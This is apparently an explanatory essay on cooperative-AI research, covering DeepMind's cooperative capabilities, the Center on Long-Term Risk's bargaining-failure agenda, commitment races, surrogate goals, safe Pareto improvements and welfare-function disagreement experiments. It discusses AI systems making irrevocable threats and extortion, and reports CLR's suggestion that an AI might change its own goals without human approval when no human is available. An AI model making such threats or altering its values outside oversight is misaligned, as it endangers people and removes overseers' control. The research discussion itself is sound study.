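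The researchers measured how much attention different fields paid to pure conflict. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by the kind of game studied, then looked at which papers each field cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict. The figure was 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

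Keywords are a crude way to classify papers, as the researchers acknowledge, but many papers would have to be misclassified to produce a gap this wide. The result is good evidence that machine learning leaned more towards pure conflict than neighbouring fields did. It is weaker evidence that machine learning neglected mixed-motive games, because at least 85% of its multi-agent citations were to work on something other than pure conflict, and the researchers give no separate figure for mixed motives.

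### Four skills and four games

Dafoe and colleagues divide cooperative capabilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and driving illustrates each. A self-driving car has to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it (understanding) and warn the cars behind it about debris (communication). To cross a busy lane, it may need to assure another driver that it won't stop there (commitment). Congestion charges could make all drivers better off (institutions).

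The researchers also use four small games to show what goes wrong without these capabilities. In the table, C stands for cooperating (hunting stag, or swerving in Chicken) and D for defecting, except in the assurance game, where the letters only label the two options. The row player's move and payoff come first. The last three games also appear, with different payoffs, in Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

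| Moves | One-sided assurance | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| C, D | −0.1, 0 | −1.2, 0 | 0.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| D, C | 0, 0.5 | 0, −1.2 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| D, D | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

**Understanding.** In the assurance game, two researchers each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, while Row is happy to work on either problem if Column does too. If Row knows this, both choose C and get a payoff of 1 each. If Row doesn't know it, and thinks Column is less than about 52% likely to choose C, Row has a higher expected payoff from choosing D. The two then work on different problems and get 0 and 0.5, only because Row didn't know what Column wanted.

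Dafoe and colleagues count behaviour that training has adapted to a partner as understanding, even if it involves no conscious reasoning, so by their definition the wolves in Wolfpack had some understanding of each other. They warn that more understanding can sometimes hurt cooperation. If two players know exactly how many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma they will play, they can reason backwards from the last round and conclude that they should defect from the start. Players who can't follow the argument that far may go on cooperating.

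**Communication.** In Stag Hunt, hunters who know all the payoffs can still end up in the worse of the two equilibria because neither knows what the other will do. Talking can solve this. If Row says "stag" and Column believes it, Column hunts stag, and Row's best move is then to hunt stag as promised.

This works partly because a hare hunter here gets 0 whatever the other player does, and so has no reason to lie. In the version that Leibo and colleagues used in 2017, a hare hunter gets 3 if the other player hunts stag and only 1 otherwise. A player who planned to hunt hare would therefore still want the other to hunt stag, so a promise to hunt stag would prove little. Talk is even less useful in Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve, and a driver who hears "I'm going straight" can pretend not to have heard. Dafoe and colleagues suggest costly signals as one way around this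 problem, since a signal that is too hard to fake can be informative even when the sender has reasons to deceive.

**Commitment.** If Row can credibly commit to driving straight, Column's best reply is to swerve, so they avoid a crash and Row gets 1.5 while Column gets 0.5. In the mixed equilibrium described earlier, each driver goes straight half the time and expects 0.75. Row's commitment therefore raises the combined payoff from 1.5 to 2 but leaves Column worse off. Column also has a reason to commit first, and if both drivers commit to going straight, they crash. The researchers acknowledge that commitment can support threats as well as promises, but they expect broad gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm.

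The Prisoner's Dilemma requires a more complex commitment. If Row commits to cooperate unconditionally, Column can defect and get a payoff of 1.5. But if Row commits to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so Column cooperates. Better information or more communication would not have helped, because each player already knows everything relevant and still gains by defecting.

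Conditional commitments like this are hard to construct. Some American states have attempted one by agreeing to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only if enough states join. Dafoe and colleagues think AI research could make such commitments easier to construct. For example, software might execute a contract automatically, and tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors could establish what happened in an accident.

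**Institutions.** Players may have no way to bind themselves in a single game, but a suitable social structure can change what is in their interest. The simplest change is to repeat the game. Suppose Column faces a tit-for-tat player in the Prisoner's Dilemma and values each round at γ times the one before. Cooperating for ever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Defecting for ever is worth 1.5, since Column gets that much in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is the better of the two if

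1/(1 − γ) > 1.5, which means γ > 1/3.

So Column needs to care about the next round at least a third as much as this one. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" uses "institutions" to mean anything from conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, to norms that people enforce informally and laws that a government enforces. Institutions often work by improving the other three capabilities. A reputation system, for instance, lets people learn how others have behaved and gives everyone something to lose by breaking a promise. The four categories are a way to organise research, and a single remedy may belong to several of them.

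### The theorists of war and the place of bargaining

In the section on commitment, Dafoe and colleagues cite Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, for the claim that rational agents fail to cooperate only when they have problems with information or commitment. This helps explain the paper's structure, in which understanding and communication address missing information, while commitment and many institutions make promises credible.

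The Center on Long-Term Risk used the same two theorists and made bargaining central to its account of conflict. Dafoe and colleagues' paper gives bargaining one paragraph at the end of its discussion of decentralised institutions, and ends its discussion of communication with a paragraph on negotiation. Both paragraphs are mainly about how to reach agreement, such as through languages for making offers and algorithms that can find a deal in a reasonable time. The paper discusses which division would be fair in a separate section on centralised institutions, where an authority can set the rules. Bargaining was more prominent in the September 2020 announcement of the workshop, which listed "devising and negotiating suitable bargains and institutions" as the fourth capability. By December the heading was just "institutions". The paper gives bargaining surprisingly little space, given that it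 describes bargaining as one of the problems that alignment research underprioritises.

The paper also covers AI safety research only briefly. A footnote cites one recent agenda from that community that partly emphasises cooperation, a 2020 document by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. The paper cites nothing by Clifton or the Center on Long-Term Risk, although Clifton's agenda had been public for about a year. The two programmes probably took shape independently, since the August 2019 draft came before that agenda. But Dafoe and the DeepMind researchers had contacts in AI safety, and they thank Critch, Toby Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the acknowledgements.

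### The 2021 comment in Nature

In May 2021 four of the eight authors, Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel, made a shorter case for the field in the journal *Nature*, with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) summarises their argument that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people every day but have little understanding of them. They also argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research.

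That last claim went further than the 2020 paper's main argument for a new field, which was that researchers in separate disciplines would benefit from talking to each other. If other progress in AI doesn't produce cooperative skill, somebody has to work on it directly. The comment also stated a broader aim, which the University of Waterloo described as AI that "aligns fairly with human intentions, preferences and values". This aim brings back some of the alignment work that the earlier definition had left out. By this time the programme was also attracting money. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a web page from Dafoe's centre, GovAI, credits the 2020 paper with the creation of a $15 million foundation.

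Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity in the *Alignment Newsletter*, reported that the comment divided the field into three kinds of cooperation: between AI systems, as in the board game Diplomacy; between AI systems and people; and among people with help from AI, such as translation software. Shah thought that better cooperation between AI systems should make them less prone to conflict and bargaining failures, a connection the 2020 paper had barely developed.

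But Shah was unsure that multi-agent reinforcement learning, which DeepMind's group had used since 2017, was the best way to build cooperative AI. Shah suggested that it might be better to train a large language model on text first and then use human judgements to make it cooperative. The same issue of the newsletter covered recent work by the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Shah described the work's general theme as cooperative AI too, with a focus on averting s-risks.

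## The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda: catastrophic conflict as failed bargaining

Shah's description fits, but Dafoe and colleagues had started from the benefits of cooperation, while the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) started from the worst things powerful AI systems might do and worked backwards to the situations in which they might do them.

### Why start from catastrophe

In its preface to Clifton's agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk said s-risks could arise from malevolence, accident or conflict. It ranked conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected of these, and worried most about strategic threats, in which one party threatens harm unless another gives way. It thought that threats made against "altruistic values" by powerful AI systems, or by people with AI assistance, might be among the largest sources of future suffering.

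An AI system indifferent to people might kill them in pursuit of some other goal, but it would have no particular reason to make them suffer. A system trying to extort a concession does have a reason, if its victim cares about suffering. Giving one system good values therefore doesn't protect it from another system's threats, and may even give the other system something to exploit.

Rohin Shah made the point about indifferent systems in a comment on the preface. He thought the agenda was sensible for anyone who ranks s-risks far above all other risks. For everyone else, he expected more from research aimed directly at indifferent systems, because that failure seemed to him more likely and easier to address by technical means.

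The Center on Long-Term Risk thought that people without its priorities should care about conflict too. In a later overview of its research, Clifton argues that conflict between AI systems could threaten humanity's survival directly, make other disasters more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. Clifton also suggests that preventing only the worst conflicts should be easier than getting everything else right as well. But Clifton concedes that more general research might be a better way to prevent them, and that the case for research on conflict is clearer for people who prioritise reducing suffering.

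In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to argue that AI systems with the right values could still fight. The American and Soviet governments would both have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Torges thinks both would probably have preferred complete surrender to the war they were risking. Two AI systems that serve their owners faithfully could end up in the same position with more destructive weapons.

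Clifton expects the losses from failed bargaining to grow with the power of the parties. DeepMind's agents learned by trial and error over 40,000 games of Gathering, but a large enough disaster might happen only once, so nobody could learn to avoid it that way. This is a good reason to study catastrophic conflict before it happens, even for someone who thinks it unlikely.

### Beyond the social dilemma

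Clifton's agenda nevertheless opens with the same games that DeepMind's researchers used. Clifton writes that many of the relevant failures can be understood as mutual defection in a social dilemma, and describes DeepMind's sequential social dilemmas as suitable environments for using existing machine learning tools to study cooperation.

DeepMind's agents learned through reward whether to cooperate. In Clifton's sketch of how agents might cooperate, the agents or their overseers instead start by simulating how different policies would work out. They then bargain over a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for the group, and deploy the policies that score highest. Each agent watches for signs that the other has broken the agreement, and switches to a punishment policy if it finds them. The harshest punishment is to minimise the other agent's payoff forever after one defection. Clifton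 considers this extremely dangerous, although in theory it keeps both sides to the agreement if they can detect defections with certainty.

Clifton then argues that simple games cannot adequately model many interactions. Two states on the brink of war have private information about their strength and how much a war would harm them. They can negotiate for months and partly monitor each other's preparations. Advanced AI may change matters further, because AI systems may be better than people at making credible commitments, modelling one another, and modifying themselves or building successors. (CLR's researchers later also objected that each of DeepMind's dilemmas has only one obvious form of cooperation.) Clifton turns for richer models to political scientists who study war as a form of bargaining.

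### Fearon's puzzle

War is costly even for the winner. Two states that could foresee how a war would probably end could agree on a corresponding settlement now and save the cost of fighting. In 1995 James Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to do this, and defended three explanations:

1. **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own chances that the other does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them.
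2. **Commitment problems.** The sides cannot credibly promise to keep to a settlement.
3. **Indivisible stakes.** They cannot divide what they are fighting over, or compensate the side that goes without.

Clifton tests the third explanation with an example from Robert Powell, in which two countries, Row and Column, dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each country, Row would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would reduce each country's payoff by 2. Fighting is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to Row and 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to Column.

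| | Column surrenders | Column fights |
|---|---|---|
| Row surrenders | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Row fights | 10, 0 | 5, 1 |

Each country does better by fighting than by surrendering, whatever the other does, so if these are the only moves available, they go to war. If both surrender, neither gets the territory and both are worse off than if they had fought, so this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Row should accept any settlement that gives it at least 5, which is what it expects from war. Column expects 1 from war, so it should be willing to let Row have up to 9. Any settlement that gives Row between 5 and 9 is therefore better than war for both countries. The width of this range, 4, is the combined cost of the war.

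If the two countries can't divide the territory, they can hold a lottery in which Row wins with probability 0.7. Row then expects 7 and Column expects 3, each 2 more than from fighting. Clifton imagines a war simulator that both countries trust to pick the winner at the right odds. Because a lottery can replace a division, Clifton regards private information and commitment problems as more plausible causes of war than indivisibility.

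### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Now suppose the countries have different information. Row puts its chance of winning at 0.9, and Column puts Row's chance at 0.4. Row expects 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 from war, so it demands at least 7. Column believes its own chance is 0.6 and expects 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4, so it offers Row at most 6, and no share satisfies both. Together they expect 11 from a war that would leave them only 6 after each loses 2 by fighting.

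A peaceful division exists only if

(Row's estimate − Column's estimate) × value of the territory ≤ combined cost of war.

Here the left side is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the right side is 4.

The countries could close the gap by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate. If Column's real chance is 0.3 and it convinces Row that the figure is 0.6, the smallest share it can plausibly hold out for rises from 1 to 4. Row knows this, so it may not believe Column even when Column is telling the truth.

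Costlier wars leave more room for agreement. In this example, a cost of 2.5 to each side would be just enough to make a deal possible again. Clifton reports a more general result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay. In their model, countries know what war would cost but not how strong the other side is. A peaceful settlement exists if and only if the costs are high enough, and it must give each side at least as much as that side would expect from fighting if it were as strong as it could be.

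This is somewhat reassuring about very destructive weapons, but the model also assumes that the two sides agree about how likely each possible level of strength is. Clifton doubts that they always would. They could ask a third party to estimate the odds, but would then have to agree on which one. Torges notes that separately trained AI systems might form different expectations because their networks started with different random numbers or because they met different opponents in training. More evidence might not bring their expectations closer, since opponents have reasons to hide what they are like.

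### When one side cannot trust the other to keep a deal

Even the lottery depends on trust, because if Row loses the draw, it gets nothing by honouring the result but still expects 5 from a war.

The problem is worse if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose both countries agree that Row's chance of winning is 0.7 today and that Column's new weapons will cut it to 0.2 next year. Suppose also that only long-term control of the territory matters. A war next year would be worth 0 to Row and 6 to Column, so Column will then refuse any deal that leaves Row with more than 4. A war today is worth 5 to Row, so Row has a reason to attack now.

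Both countries would prefer a permanent agreement that gave Row, say, 6. But Column will have an incentive to reopen the agreement when it is stronger, and Row knows this. Neither side has private information, yet they fight because, much as before, the expected loss from Row's decline (0.5 × 10 = 5) is greater than the combined cost of war (4).

### Commitment races

If wars happen because states can't make binding commitments, AI systems that can make them might be more peaceful. For example, they might be able to commit by letting each other read their code. In a model that Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a computer program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a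 different program.

However, an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Once the target has refused, carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener and gains it nothing. A rational target can therefore ignore a one-off threat if the threatener is free to back down. If the threatener has removed that option, the target has to take the threat seriously.

This can start what Daniel Kokotajlo called a commitment race. In the game of Chicken, each driver wants to be the first to commit to driving on, for instance by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. If both do so at once, they crash. AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might hurry to make threats irrevocable for the same reason.

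AI systems may race to commit to incompatible demands even if neither is mistaken about the payoffs. In its agenda on conflict between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Checking what the other has done takes time, so both might lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if it turned out to be incompatible with the other's. But a rival that knew about this promise could demand more, so each may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

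Greater transparency could prevent dangerous commitments or encourage them. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished, but a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver is watching. Clifton leaves the overall effect as an open question and warns that research on credibility could make threats more effective.

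Clifton's agenda suggests one fairly simple remedy, which is for an agent to commit to carrying out its threat only if the other side refuses a particular split of the prize. Both agents should prefer this if the split gives each of them more than they expect from the race. But what they should expect depends on the equilibrium, and Chicken has three. Clifton suggests using the one in which both agents randomise, then applying a standard rule to choose among the splits that give both of them more. The scheme is brittle, as Clifton says, because it fails if the agents use different rules or estimate the payoffs differently. CLR's more distinctive proposals try to limit the damage from conflict without first settling who should get what.

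### Surrogate goals

Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed the first of these proposals at CLR. They suggested that an agent could protect what it cares about by adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal it does not really value, such as keeping a harmless button unpressed. The agent would then respond to threats to press the button exactly as it would to threats against its true goals.

Clifton illustrates the idea with the payoffs below, in which the target's true payoff comes first and the threatener's second.

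| | Threaten true goal | Threaten surrogate goal | Make no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

Without the middle column, this is a dangerous game with two equilibria in which both players make a definite choice. In one, the threatener makes a threat and the target gives in. In the other, the threatener makes no threat because the target would refuse. If each player plays the equilibrium they prefer, the threatener carries out the threat, and the payoffs are −10 and −2.

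The middle column gives the threatener an option that is never worse for it than the original threat. If the target gives in, the threatener gets 5 either way. If the target refuses, the threatener loses 1.9 by pressing the button instead of 2 by carrying out the original threat. A rational threatener therefore threatens to press the button, and when negotiations fail, it presses the button and the target loses nothing. The target still loses 5 whenever it gives in, so surrogate goals make carried-out threats harmless to the target but don't stop extortion.

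The target has to act as if it lost 10 whenever the button is pressed. If it ignored threats against the button, the threatener would go back to threatening its true goal. Clifton lists several obstacles. Advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify, so the threatener may not believe the surrogate goal is real. Designers would have to train the system to give in to the new threats about as often as it would have given in to the old ones. The same reasoning could also lead the target to adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third, each slightly easier to threaten. It could then give up far more in total than it would have with only one.

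### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalized the idea behind surrogate goals in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They define a safe Pareto improvement as a change to a game that is certain to leave no player worse off than they would be under default play.

Their main example involves two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each leaves the decision to an expert representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, which gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. Each country therefore does better by raising an army, whatever the other does. The table gives the payoffs to Aliceland and Bobbesia if both raise armies or neither does.

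| Aliceland's move, Bobbesia's move | Both have armies | Neither has an army | What the representatives are told to assume without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Demand, refrain | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, demand | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Refrain, refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

By default, both countries raise armies and their representatives play a version of Chicken, in which two demands mean war. The improvement works as follows:

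1. Each country tells its representative not to raise an army, on condition that the other country gives the same instruction.
2. Each also tells its representative to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3, as a war would be, although without armies it is really worth 1.
3. The representatives now face the same choice as before, so they make the same demands as they would have made with armies.
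4. If both demand the desert, the countries have a harmless dispute and get 1 each instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth what it was before.

The change would not be safe without the pretence in the second step. If the representatives used the true payoffs, each would demand the desert, because demanding would be better whatever the other did. Both countries would then get 1, which is worse for a country whose representative would otherwise have got the whole desert, worth 2.

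The countries don't need to predict what their representatives will do, because the new instructions would benefit both countries whatever the odds of war, provided that war was possible. For example, if the representatives played the equilibrium in which both randomise, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time. War would break out one time in sixteen, and each country would expect a payoff of 0.75. The new instructions would raise this to 1.

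Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose a move that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such moves does not change how they play. The second is that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. Both are plausible for expert players. The requirements for the countries are harder to meet, because each has to see the other's instructions and be sure that they are binding. Otherwise, a country might give up its army alone and be open to invasion.

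### How often they exist, and who chooses between them

The desert is a convenient example because the game contains a harmless copy of its dangerous part. In ordinary Chicken, neither move is always worse than the other, so no move can be removed and there is no harmless copy to play instead.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) measured how often this difficulty arises. They generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine moves per player. The original kind of safe Pareto improvement existed in only about 6% of the games. They then let the players first play a copy of the game with tokens that had no effect by themselves, after committing to act and pay each other according to the result. Improvements now existed in 46% of the games, although in about 70% of those only one player could gain.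 Random games are a poor guide to how often real disputes would allow such an arrangement, but the comparison suggests that the ability to make payments matters a great deal.

In some versions of Chicken, payments between the players are still not enough. In one, a crash is worth −9 to each driver, and every other outcome gives the two a total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is for the drivers to sell an outside investor the right to receive 24 if the tokens indicate a crash, and to split the price. If the tokens do indicate a crash, the drivers avoid it, collect their total of 6 and pay the investor 24, which leaves them with −9 each, as if they had crashed. An investor who expects each driver to choose the risky move one time in six would pay up to 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 for this right. At that price, each driver gains 1/3 whatever happens. The method assumes that people can buy and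 sell everything at stake, which would be difficult to arrange if the stake were a country's survival.

There may also be several safe Pareto improvements, each favouring a different player. Bargaining over which to adopt could then fail in the same way as the original bargaining. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. In its example, two people's AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

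Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite because it expects the other to yield. DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step, in which the assistants check whether their choices clash and, if so, switch to a better outcome that both have said they would accept. Here that could be the third slot. It is worth 1 to each person, no more than they would have got by accepting the other's favourite, so offering it gives the other assistant no extra reason to hold out.

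The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player will want a program that guarantees at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. They also show that no higher payoff can be guaranteed in general. They assume that the programs can read each other exactly and that the players are certain nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. Center on Long-Term Risk staff are now trying to relax these assumptions, partly because an agent might bargain harder against an opponent it knows has a fallback.

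### Higher demands and missed opportunities

Agents that expect conflict to be harmless might make larger demands, just as people with insurance sometimes take less care. Their opponents could refuse to take part if they would lose more from the larger demands than they would gain from safer conflict. In its recent agenda, CLR considers two possible conditions for taking part. Under the first, an agent must make the same demands whether or not its opponent participates. Under the second, which is stricter, even expecting the opponent to participate must not affect the agent's demands. CLR has not settled which condition is necessary. If it is the stricter one, AI systems may have to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining decisions, so that whoever sets their demands has something to lose from threats against the surrogate.

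Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the theory. A safe Pareto improvement is better than some default way of playing, but that does not show that Aliceland should adopt it, because a third set of instructions might be better still. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by starting from any programs the players might have chosen rather than from a single default. This makes the argument stronger but more dependent on their assumptions about beliefs.

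One reader of CLR's recent agenda asked why AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous would not work this out for themselves. CLR agrees that they probably would, but thinks someone might first prevent them from acting on it. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit the damage from later threats. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available to ask. It also plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, although it is unsure how much it could learn about future systems this way.

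## Is there one cooperative outcome, or several?

Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements do not settle who should get what. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also wanted to know how AI systems would decide this, and thought the games DeepMind and others had studied barely raised the question. In *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, Clifton writes that these social dilemmas have "a single compelling" cooperative outcome. Real disputes have many, and the parties disagree about which to choose. Countries that all want lower emissions may still fail to agree on a treaty because they disagree about how to share the cuts fairly.

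Stastny and colleagues, who included Allan Dafoe of DeepMind, developed this objection into a theory and a set of experiments in 2021.

### When fairness gives no single answer

Stastny and colleagues imagine two companies that train negotiating systems separately and release them without any prior agreement. How easily the systems can cooperate depends on the game they are playing. Two friends who want to go to a concert together and don't mind which one may still miss each other, perhaps because of a bad phone line, but they have no disagreement to resolve. The paper calls this a pure coordination problem.

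In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, the friends prefer different concerts, but a coin toss is an obvious compromise. Stastny and colleagues explain why using welfare functions, which score outcomes for a group. They expect a reasonable welfare function to be impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names doesn't change the score. In a symmetric game, every impartial welfare function supports the coin toss.

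Impartiality also rules out some demands in asymmetric games. Suppose one agreement gives two players 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. Both are Pareto-optimal, since the second player does slightly better under the second agreement. But if the players' payoffs in the second agreement are swapped, they get 11 and 1, which is worse for both than 15 and 10. No impartial rule that favours gains for everyone can therefore prefer the second agreement, so a player who holds out for it is unreasonable.

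Other asymmetric games leave several reasonable agreements to choose from. Stastny and colleagues use this one:

| | Second friend: Bach | Second friend: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First friend: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First friend: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The friends could go to Bach, go to Stravinsky, or toss a fair coin. Three common welfare functions each recommend something different:

| Plan | Expected payoffs | Sum | Worst-off player | Product |
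|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

The sum of payoffs (the utilitarian rule) favours Bach, and the payoff of the worst-off player (the egalitarian rule) favours Stravinsky. The product is the rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950. It multiplies what each player gains compared with having no agreement, which here is worth 0. If a coin lands on Bach with probability p, the product is

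(2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p²

which is highest at p = ½. A fourth rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each player the same fraction of the most they could hope for. It also recommends the fair coin, which gives the first friend 3 out of a possible 4 and the second 1.5 out of a possible 2.

Each of these rules has problems. The first two require a common unit for comparing the friends' enjoyment. If the second friend's enjoyment were measured in units a third as large, the payoffs would become 4 and 3 for Bach, and 2 and 6 for Stravinsky. Stravinsky would now have the higher sum and Bach the higher payoff for the worst-off player, although nothing about the friends had changed. The other two rules would still select the fair coin, but they have different faults. Under Nash's rule, a player can end up worse off because the available outcomes have improved.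 Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, the choice between two agreements can depend on a third that nobody chooses.

Suppose each friend sends an AI assistant. The first friend's assistant maximises the sum and goes to Bach, while the second's protects the worst-off player and goes to Stravinsky. Both friends get 0. This is normative disagreement, a clash between agents built to follow different reasonable welfare functions. It doesn't require selfishness, because if the assistants swapped rules, each would go to the concert the other's owner prefers and they would still miss each other.

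### Training agents together and apart

Two people would probably sort this out after missing a concert or two. Stastny and colleagues tested whether trained agents would do the same, using two learning methods already known to produce cooperation.

The first was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner changes its policy in whichever direction raises its own expected payoff. A LOLA agent also allows for how its change will affect what the other agent learns next. Player 1 updates its policy by this rule:

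θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here θ₁ is the set of numbers that define player 1's policy, and V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected payoffs. ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to player 1's and player 2's policies, and δ and η set the step sizes. The term δ ∇₁V₁ is ordinary learning. The last term pushes player 1 towards policies that lead player 2 to learn behaviour that benefits player 1. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) credits LOLA with finding tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the method does not specify which outcome is fair.

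The second was a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, Lerer and Peysakhovich's method of switching from a cooperative policy to a punishing one when the other agent defects. In the original, the cooperative policy maximised the sum of payoffs. Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose any welfare function, and tried both the plain sum and the sum minus a penalty for inequality. The penalty was calculated from running totals that gave recent rewards more weight, like those in the envy and guilt formula from DeepMind's 2018 experiments. They also made the punishment harsher by training the punishing policy to minimise the other agent's reward.

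The agents played four games:

| Game | Social dilemma | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coins | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Bargaining version of Coins | Yes | Yes |

Stastny and colleagues designed the last game themselves. Two coins appear on a grid at a time. Players can collect the "cooperation" coin only by moving onto it together, but the "disagreement" coin belongs to one player, who can take it alone. The players earn the most in total if they always take the cooperation coin, but one of them gains more from it than the other. A rule that values equality therefore lets the disadvantaged player occasionally take a disagreement coin without punishment.

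Each agent played with a partner from the same training run (self-play) and with partners from separate runs (cross-play), which simulated agents built by different companies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and ordinary Coins, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In the two bargaining games, scores were slightly lower in cross-play than in self-play when agents had the same welfare function, and much lower when they had different ones.

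The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one cooperative outcome. All the LOLA agents learned to cooperate, so each could cooperate with a partner from any other training run. In the concert game, LOLA agents also did well with the partners they had trained with, but different runs settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes. An agent that had learned to choose Bach could therefore be paired with one that had learned to choose Stravinsky, and the two could fail to coordinate. Stastny and colleagues add that unmodified LOLA would also fail in the symmetric version of the game. A coin toss is an obvious compromise to a person, but these agents had no way to propose one.

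The tit-for-tat agents failed differently in each bargaining game. In the concert game, neither agent counted its partner's choice of the other concert as defection, so neither had a reason to change its behaviour. In the bargaining version of Coins, an agent mistook behaviour its partner considered fair for defection and punished its partner.

Some of the researchers' choices sharpened these contrasts. In the concert game, some agents that were supposed to maximise the sum learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. In the bargaining version of Coins, nearly all the LOLA agents found egalitarian outcomes. The researchers applied the label "utilitarian" to the agents whose outcomes were slightly closer to the highest total, and pairing these with the others caused little extra failure. The experiments are good evidence that agents with incompatible norms fail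 to cooperate, but they don't show how often separately trained agents would have incompatible norms, because in the clearest cases the researchers had given the agents different norms on purpose.

### Agents that can change their norm

Stastny and colleagues proposed that agents should be able to follow more than one norm. By a norm they mean a set of acceptable policies, a way of detecting violations and a punishment for them. A norm-adaptive policy chooses among several norms according to what has happened so far. Their version modifies the tit-for-tat agent by giving it a list of welfare functions:

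1. The agent picks a welfare function from its list, either at random or in order of preference.
2. If its partner is merely following a different welfare function, the agent picks again.
3. If its partner is actually defecting, the agent punishes it.

Checking for disagreement before defection prevents the agent from punishing a partner for having a different idea of fairness. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. In the bargaining version of Coins, the cross-play scores were as follows, where 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the welfare functions and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate:

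| First agent's list | Second agent: sum only | Second agent: equality only | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

("Equality" here means the sum with a penalty for inequality.)

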